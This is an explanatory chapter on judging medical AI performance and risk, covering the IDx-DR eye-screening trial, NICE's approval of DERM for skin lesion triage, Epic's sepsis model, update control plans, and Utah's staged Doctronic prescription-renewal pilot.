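A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of people without the disease whom it clears. If 100 patients at a clinic have an eye disease and the test flags 87 of them, its sensitivity is 87 per cent. If 900 do not have the disease and the test clears 810 of them, its specificity is 90 per cent.

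Most programs produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a positive result. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. A program that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent but be useless, so sensitivity and specificity need to be considered together.

### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness, but treatment works best when doctors find it early. IDx-DR checks for it in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office, without a clinician reading the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

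The FDA relied on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took two pictures of each eye, and IDx-DR reported whether the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

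Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing what IDx-DR had found, and the majority grade counted as the truth. For the 819 patients with both results, the comparison was:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not | 25 | 556 |

This gives a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent and a specificity of 89.5 per cent. Partway through, the trial started recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough people with the eye disease. After a correction for this, the main results were a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent.

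The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and the lead author worked there. To limit IDx's influence, an outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended.

Most of the missed disease was at an early stage. The Wisconsin photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy in only one of the 25 missed patients. Retinal scans revealed some swelling that the photographs did not show, and counting those cases, IDx-DR missed 4 of 51 patients with sight-threatening disease.

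The main results leave out 73 patients who completed the procedures. IDx-DR could not get a good enough image for 33 of them, and 10 of those had the disease. The other 40 had no complete grade from Wisconsin. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

### Who chose the minimum performance

The trial's pre-set targets were 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues write that they had discussed these targets with the FDA, and that the figures reflected expected enrolment and "pre-specified regulatory requirements". The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), gives the same reason in almost the same words. Neither document explains why it would be acceptable to miss 15 in every 100 patients with the disease, but not 20.

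A later study of another eye-screening program, *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, states that the FDA "mandated" the two figures, but the FDA does not seem to apply them to every device. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) lists minimums of 82 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity for a rival device that the FDA cleared in 2022.

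The statistical test was also less demanding than the targets suggest, because its thresholds were 75 per cent for sensitivity and 77.5 per cent for specificity. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the 85 per cent target. The evidence on specificity was stronger, because its whole interval was above the target.

The FDA made its final decision by weighing benefits against risks. According to its summary, the application contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, so there is no sign that the people who would bear the risk of a missed diagnosis helped decide whether to accept it.

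### From rates to people

Suppose clinics screen 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 1,000 have more than mild retinopathy. With the trial's main results, they can expect:

| | 1,000 ill | 9,000 not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to an eye specialist | 872 | 837 |
| Cleared | 128 | 8,163 |

Only about half of the 1,709 people referred have the disease. In the trial, 73 per cent of positive results were correct, because 24 per cent of the patients had the disease, compared with 10 per cent here. The chance that a positive result is correct therefore depends on how common the disease is among the people screened, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The number of missed patients ranges from 88 to 182 across the confidence interval for sensitivity.

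The 837 healthy people would usually just have an eye examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway, so the FDA saw no significant risk to them. Their examinations could still delay other patients if eye specialists are scarce.

The harm to the 128 people missed depends on how soon they are screened again. The FDA argued that retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening gives more chances to find it. A negative result comes with the instruction to "rescreen in 12 months", according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). If all 128 came back and the program again missed 12.8 per cent, about 16 would remain undetected. If only half came back, about 72 would remain undetected, including the 64 who stayed away and 8 whom the program missed twice.

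That calculation assumes that the result of a second test is independent of the first, which the FDA's own summary gives reason to doubt. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure 10 times, and 23 of them got the same result every time a result was possible. This consistency, though usually desirable, suggests that if IDx-DR misses someone, it would probably miss them again the next day. It has a better chance of detecting the disease a year later if the disease has become more obvious, but the patient will have had another year of damage by then.

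The harm also depends on what care the patients would otherwise have had. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* said that about half of patients do not see their eye doctor every year. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 ill people would have had an examination, and that it would have found every case:

- Without IDx-DR, doctors find 500 cases.
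- If IDx-DR replaces the examination for everyone, it finds 872. But 64 people who would have had a diagnosis now go without one.
- If only the people who would have skipped the examination use IDx-DR, doctors and software together find 936, and nobody is worse off.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly found only 33, 34 or 73 per cent of cases. If IDx-DR replaced examinations by doctors like these, detection would improve for both groups. But an eye doctor also looks for other diseases. IDx-DR did not flag 6 of the trial's 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and its label carries a warning that it does not screen for that disease.

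Finding the disease helps only if the patient then gets treatment. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* notes that earlier US studies of screening in primary care contain little information on whether patients with a positive or unclear result were seen afterwards.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, and it accepts some liability for errors by contract. Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians usually bear this liability, so the contract relieves the doctor of it.

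### DERM and the urgent skin cancer pathway

British dermatologists receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60 per cent of them urgent, for suspected skin cancer. Only 6 per cent of the urgent cases turn out to be cancer. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, is meant to remove harmless cases from the urgent queue. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) sets out how the NHS may use it.

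Staff photograph the mole or other lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then classifies the lesion, using the most serious type if the lesion shows features of several. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for, and a dermatologist doesn't have to look at the picture. If DERM labels it as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. About a quarter of lesions on the pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair obscures them or they are on the palms, soles or nails.

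NICE reviewed several sets of results for detecting cancer without a human check:

| Data | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 study | 94.0% | 97.0% (from images) | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003 study | 96.0% | 93.8% (in person) | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Two NHS trusts | 96–100% | | 70.1–73.4% | |
| Company's data from NHS use, 2020–2023 | 97% | | | |

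The figures for the two trusts come from *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023). They cover 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes. Three of the paper's six authors worked for Skin Analytics.

If 6 per cent of 10,000 lesions were cancerous, as is usual, DERM would miss 18 of the 600 cancers at a sensitivity of 97 per cent and 36 at 94 per cent. Its benefit is less certain. About 6,900 of the 9,400 harmless lesions would leave the urgent queue at a specificity of 73 per cent. But the company assumed 42 per cent in its own economic model, based on use in practice, and only about 3,900 would leave at that rate. Some of those patients would move to the queue for routine appointments, so NICE's clinical experts doubted how much of dermatologists' time DERM would free.

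A dermatologist could check every lesion that DERM marks for discharge. NICE's outside assessors estimated that this would raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 per cent, or 18 more of the 600 cancers found. At a specificity of 42 per cent, dermatologists would have to check about 220 discharges for each extra cancer found. They would also keep many patients without cancer in the queue. At the two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40 to 50 per cent of the discharges DERM recommended.

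### How NICE came to accept the risk

In August 2024, NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 allows its use for three years while the company collects more evidence. The recommendation changed partly because of a dispute about procedure. After objections to the committee's decision, a separate panel concluded that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, which involves judging whether the NHS can manage the risks while research continues. The panel decided that NICE would have recommended DERM under that framework.

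The committee's lay members had preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about AI working without a professional's review. Other patients, interviewed at four sites that used DERM, were very satisfied with the service, especially its speed, although some said a professional's review was important to them.

NICE's criterion for missed cancers was close to "no worse than before". The committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists. That is much weaker than evidence that DERM is as sensitive, and neither study that compared them tested for equivalence. In DERM-005, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7 to 98.1 per cent, which means it could miss between 11 and 92 of every 600 cancers.

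Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the product as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer "without oversight". NICE's terms are narrower and require services to monitor DERM's accuracy regularly, use extra safeguards where necessary, and have a healthcare professional review its results for people with black or brown skin.

The evidence for those patients is limited. None of the participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1 per cent in DERM-005 did. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so even a large study contains few cancers in these groups. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small. Even if a system detected ten cancers out of ten, its true sensitivity could still be 75 per cent.

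Skin Analytics told NICE that healthcare professionals are less accurate on darker skin and more often put patients with darker skin on non-urgent lists, where they may wait up to a year. The company has an interest in saying so, but NICE also notes that these patients have had later diagnoses and worse outcomes. Requiring a professional's review protects them from an untested program but doesn't correct the professional's own errors. Better data would help with both problems. NICE's experts want studies to measure skin colour with an instrument, which is more accurate than the usual six-point scale. In March 2026, NICE revised its plan for collecting evidence and its discussion of accuracy on darker skin.

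### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to warn staff which patients may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 University of Michigan researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that it was 0.63 at their own hospital. At the alert threshold they tested, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays but still missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, and about one alert in eight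 was correct.

Other hospitals got quite different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. A hospital could therefore match the developer's figures, but could not assume that it would.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards. Epic had also compared the model's predictions with labels that were not based on a clinical definition of sepsis.

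Epic released a second version in 2022. It drops the earlier approach of using the same fixed formula everywhere, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. It did better than the first version at every one of them. They compared the sites at the threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

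| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs are an improvement, close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But most alerts are still false. For every 10,000 visits at Michigan, the model would correctly flag about 246 patients, miss 164 and raise a false alarm for roughly 1,600.

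The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends disregarding these early scores because they are unreliable. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42 per cent there instead of 60. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing models, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the alarm catches should include them.

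Wong and colleagues tested the alert's predictions but did not measure whether patients did better. In correctly flagged cases, the alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the hospital. That might be enough time to help if staff keep responding to alerts even though most are false.

### Why the same program performs differently

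The mix of patients may explain part of the higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth. Half of all visits there lasted less than about five hours, so many patients were probably not very ill. It is easier to tell a septic patient from someone with a sprained ankle than from someone recovering from major surgery, so the model could have a higher AUC there without being any better at judging the difficult patients.

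Hospitals also differ in when they order tests. One may order a blood test for nearly everyone and another only when a doctor is worried, so a missing result can mean different things. The thresholds in the table show the effect of such differences. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, even with no fault in the software.

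Measured sensitivity can change for the same patients when the disease is defined differently. In a Dutch study that *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91 per cent under one grading system for retinopathy and 68 per cent under another. A difference in how experts identified the disease may also explain much of the apparent fall in sensitivity between laboratory and clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97 per cent in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same flat photographs that the software used. The experts in the 2018 trial had stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice the area, and could see disease that was barely visible in the photographs IDx-DR used. The trial's novice photographers probably lowered the figure as well.

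Researchers also differ over how to count patients who have no usable image. *From validation to public health impact* reports a pooled sensitivity of 94 per cent from 34 studies of AI eye screening in use, but only for images good enough to grade. If 10 per cent of ill patients had unusable images and nobody followed them up, the program would find 94 per cent of the other 90 per cent, or about 85 per cent of everyone who is ill. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, both sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers counted patients with unusable images.

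Performance can also change over time at a single hospital as the population gets older, a laboratory changes its equipment, or doctors adopt a new treatment guideline. Successful alerts can make measured performance look worse. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as false. If the hospital later retrained the model on those records, the model might rate similar patients as low risk.

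### Updates and monitoring

As with the AI scribe, evidence from one version of a program may not hold for the next. In a commentary on the study of DERM at two NHS trusts, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the company modified the algorithm partway through the study.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required a protocol stating how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and so need a new application. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the manufacturer reused data from the original trial and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7 per cent and a specificity of 90.1 per cent, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022). Reusing trial data is a fair way to show that an update has not made the software worse on the same patients, but it cannot show how well the software works with patients, cameras or staff that differ from those of 2017.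 If a developer tests many versions on the same images, it may also choose one that happens to suit those images.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer have certain updates approved in advance. Congress wrote these plans into US law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on new data or adding a camera.
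- A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the pass mark and how users will learn of the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If an update fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply. Under a similar provision in the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

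For an eye-screening program, a plan might allow a new camera if the software reaches a stated sensitivity on 300 new patients with retinopathy, with separate results for older people and those with cataracts. Someone still has to justify the pass mark, and the original trial provides little basis for choosing it. The plan should also compare every version with the original, not just with the previous version. If each update is allowed to lower sensitivity by one percentage point, five updates could lower it by five points.

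A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the device, but not changes at a hospital, such as treating different patients or no longer following up unclear results. Finding those problems requires monitoring, which has been inconsistent. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without checking them on their own patients. Their study of the second version of Epic's tool came more than three years after its release, and they knew of no earlier outside study of that version across several centres. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, despite its poor results.

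DERM has been examined more closely, partly because NICE made collecting evidence a condition of its use. The company's data from NHS services cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of these were assessed in hospital care with a recent version and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. Thomas and colleagues (2024), replying to Anderson and colleagues, cite emerging evidence that medical AI can perform worse in routine use than in studies, which is a good reason to want more complete data.

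Monitoring becomes harder once DERM discharges patients without a dermatologist's review. When a dermatologist checks every discharge, the service learns of many errors within days. Without that check, a missed cancer is discovered only if the patient seeks care again, perhaps months later and at another hospital. Until then, the case looks like a correct discharge.

The NHS could have dermatologists review a random sample of discharges. If 6 per cent of lesions are cancerous and DERM's specificity is 42 per cent, 1,000 discharges would contain about 5 missed cancers at a sensitivity of 97 per cent, and about 15 at 90 per cent. Reviewing 1,000 discharges would therefore usually reveal a fall in sensitivity of that size, and would cost £8,200 at NICE's figure of £8.20 per review by NHS staff. But the reviewers would see the same photographs as DERM and would miss some of the cancers too, so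 the service would still need to trace what later happened to the patients.

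## Prescription renewals in Utah: reducing human review in stages

Utah is running a trial in which an AI supplied by Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions with less human review at each of three stages. Licensed doctors first check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then check every renewal afterwards, and finally check only a random sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The results of the early checks therefore have to justify leaving most later renewals unreviewed.

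### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Officials and the company signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and most people first heard of the pilot in January 2026.

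A patient who has run out of refills opens an account on Doctronic's website, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise a chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests. If the AI finds no problem, it orders another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

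The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list of drugs it may renew has 192 entries, including vitamin E, ibuprofen, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The AI must refer a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

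Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. A 2024 law lets the state suspend such rules for AI trials, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, or some of its telehealth rules, against these renewals. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI decided. The waiver does not affect federal law or an injured patient's right to sue.

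### The three phases

| Phase | Who is in it | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the order goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The first phase in the agreement covers 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics (2026) reported a more cautious first phase, with 250 reviews in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so their version would require 2,250 reviews before the AI could work alone in every class.

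Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10 per cent sample, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement. The head of the state's AI office can change the phased plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no thresholds for acceptable results. The state later wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, again without giving a figure. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 would have to set its criteria for acceptable risk before seeing the results.

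### What a run without errors can show

Suppose doctors check the first 250 renewals and find no serious error, meaning one that could badly hurt the patient. If each renewal has the same probability p of a serious error, and errors are independent, the probability of finding none in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate would make such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

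(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the statistical rule applied earlier to the infusion pump and the Therac-25. For the Utah pilot, with one renewal per patient, it gives:

| Renewals checked without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
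|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 240 |

The true rate could be far lower, but the checks could not show that. One serious error among the 1,250 would raise the upper limit from 0.24 to about 0.38 per cent.

The limits are much weaker for individual drugs. Five of the 192 entries are drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, the first 250 requests would include about seven for these five. Finding no errors in those seven would be compatible with an error rate of up to 35 per cent (using the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few cases). Most of the 250 reviews could be for allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs, which would provide little evidence about the drugs most likely to kill someone.

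Sampling in phase three may also miss a sudden rise in errors. If Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month and doctors checked 5 per cent, they would review 100. Suppose a faulty update caused serious errors in 1 per cent of renewals, or 20 a month. The doctors' sample would include none of these errors in more than a third of months.

### Four assumptions behind the limits

The calculation assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the limit after 1,250 clean renewals would double to 0.48 per cent. Doctors may come to trust the software too much, as they may with other AI advice, and here they also depend on it for information. If the chatbot never asks about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewing doctor has no reason to suspect a problem with a blood thinner.

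It also assumes that the system stays the same, but the agreement provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. After a substantial change, the earlier clean run is evidence about a different system. Doctronic could rerun old cases on the new version, but that would not test how patients respond to new questions.

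The early results will hold only if future patients and drugs resemble the early ones. The state acknowledges that nobody knows how people who choose the service differ from other patients. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, hopes to add injectable drugs and GLP-1s, which treat diabetes, once the company has shown that the system is safe. Good results with tablets would be little evidence that the system is safe for these drugs.

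Finally, errors must be independent, but Pavelle says many users return immediately for a second or third prescription. If the chatbot misses a patient's kidney disease, all of that patient's renewals may be wrong for the same reason. A thousand renewals for 400 people are weaker evidence than a thousand renewals for a thousand people, so it is right that the agreement counts patients instead of requests.

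### Five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which the table converts to numbers per 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
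| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought the AI was too cautious |

According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended. This figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. Second doctors would probably have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved if they had reviewed those too.

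In the remaining 3 per cent, or about 22 of the 720, neither doctor was satisfied with the information the AI had gathered. The first phase was therefore not free of errors if every unsupported renewal counts as one, though it may have been if only serious errors count. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements as riskier than "minor-to-moderate".

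These results come from Doctronic's own doctors and analyses, though the state has begun an independent review. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

The 87 overcautious referrals also made patients wait for a doctor they may not have needed. But, as with a screening test, reducing false alarms usually means missing more problems. The state's AI office wrote that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution.

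Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one.

### Why agreement does not measure harm

In its reply to the medical licensing board, the state suggested that the board assess performance by how often the AI and doctors agree. This rate is useful because a sudden drop would show that something had changed, but it has several faults as a measure of safety.

Like an accuracy figure, the agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, however serious they are. The risk grades help, but only when the doctor and the AI disagree. If both overlook the same danger, the case counts as a success.

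A doctor's decision is also an imperfect standard. The state's memo describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, though it notes that precise national data are limited. An AI that matched those doctors perfectly would repeat their oversights, so high agreement would at best support a claim that the AI is no worse than current practice.

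A drug that was suitable in March can cause dangerous bleeding in May, long after the reviewing doctor has closed the case. The patient may go to an emergency department where nobody knows that an AI renewed the prescription, and the patient's usual doctor may not know either. Pavelle said in an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends its renewals to Surescripts, where connected clinics can look them up. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm only when the company becomes aware of it, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that the renewals are safe.

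Researchers could instead follow patients for several months and compare their hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. If 1 clinic patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm, the study would need about 23,500 people in each group to reliably detect a doubled risk. The pilot's first two phases cover 1,250. A smaller study could count patients who were overdue for blood tests or had stopped taking their drugs. These problems are much more common than serious harm but are a less direct measure of it.

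### The medical board and the case for access

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement can remain on outdated treatment for years.

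The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal. That answers the fear of immediate danger, but the board's argument applies mostly to the later phases, when doctors will no longer review every renewal. The state also pointed out that doctors had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. The agreement included a promise to share performance results with the board, so it is odd that nobody told the board about the pilot before it began.

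The case for the pilot is that running out of drugs also harms patients. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the US are associated with patients not taking medication as prescribed, and a survey in which 22.1 per cent of Utah adults had no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. However, faster renewals would not help people who stop taking their drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. The state acknowledged on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

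An example with invented figures shows how close the balance of benefit and harm could be. Suppose that 10,000 of every 100,000 people who use the service would otherwise have gone without their drug, and that this would have seriously harmed 1 in 500 of them. The service then prevents 20 cases of harm. Suppose also that its serious error rate is 240 in 100,000, the highest still plausible after 1,250 renewals without a serious error, and that 1 in 10 of those errors leads to harm. The service would then cause 24 cases of harm, but at half that error rate it would cause 12 and do more good than harm. Even perfect results in the first two phases could not distinguish between these two error rates.

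Critics wanted the AI to consult patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not blood pressure, kidney tests or the reason a hospital told someone to stop a drug. In the memo, dated 6 May, the state replied that existing services often lack this information too. For example, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, for up to 30 days or in the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. But the state acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that records matter most in the long-term care that Doctronic provides.

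The AI office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. It decided against making this mandatory because that would shut out some of the people with the worst access to care. It also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Yet in the same memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory results before renewals of two blood thinners and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. It also proposed a blood test and a doctor's visit for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These controls are sensible, but they show that renewing some drugs on the list required more information than the AI had.

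According to the memo, the value of the pilot's data was also expected to outweigh the remaining risk. Much of that value will go to future patients, while current patients bear the risk, so officials are partly accepting a risk on other people's behalf. Patients consent to take part, but they can hardly judge the risk when nobody knows the error rate.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

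### Who answers for an error, and who controls the scope

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But the state found that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and denied any doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which at $4 per renewal would usually be $200. The state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about AI renewals.

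Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor makes major changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the product first received. Doctronic hopes to add injectables and reduce referrals, and both changes would need a fresh assessment. The agreement provides some protection, since the AI may renew only listed drugs and the state must approve changes to the plan in writing. But it does not specify how much new evidence a change requires. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, nonetheless credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the early reviews.

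The FDA could have required evidence before launch, as it did for IDx-DR, the eye-screening program. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Some experts in Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) argue that the AI comes under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical care. Doctronic's executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. By July the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the version of the story that the Utah station KUER carried.

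As a result, Doctronic did not have to run a trial like the one for IDx-DR. Its proposal to the state relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

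On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft physiotherapy plans for pelvic floor problems, and Nolla Health will write new prescriptions for acne. The state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report their findings. Third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

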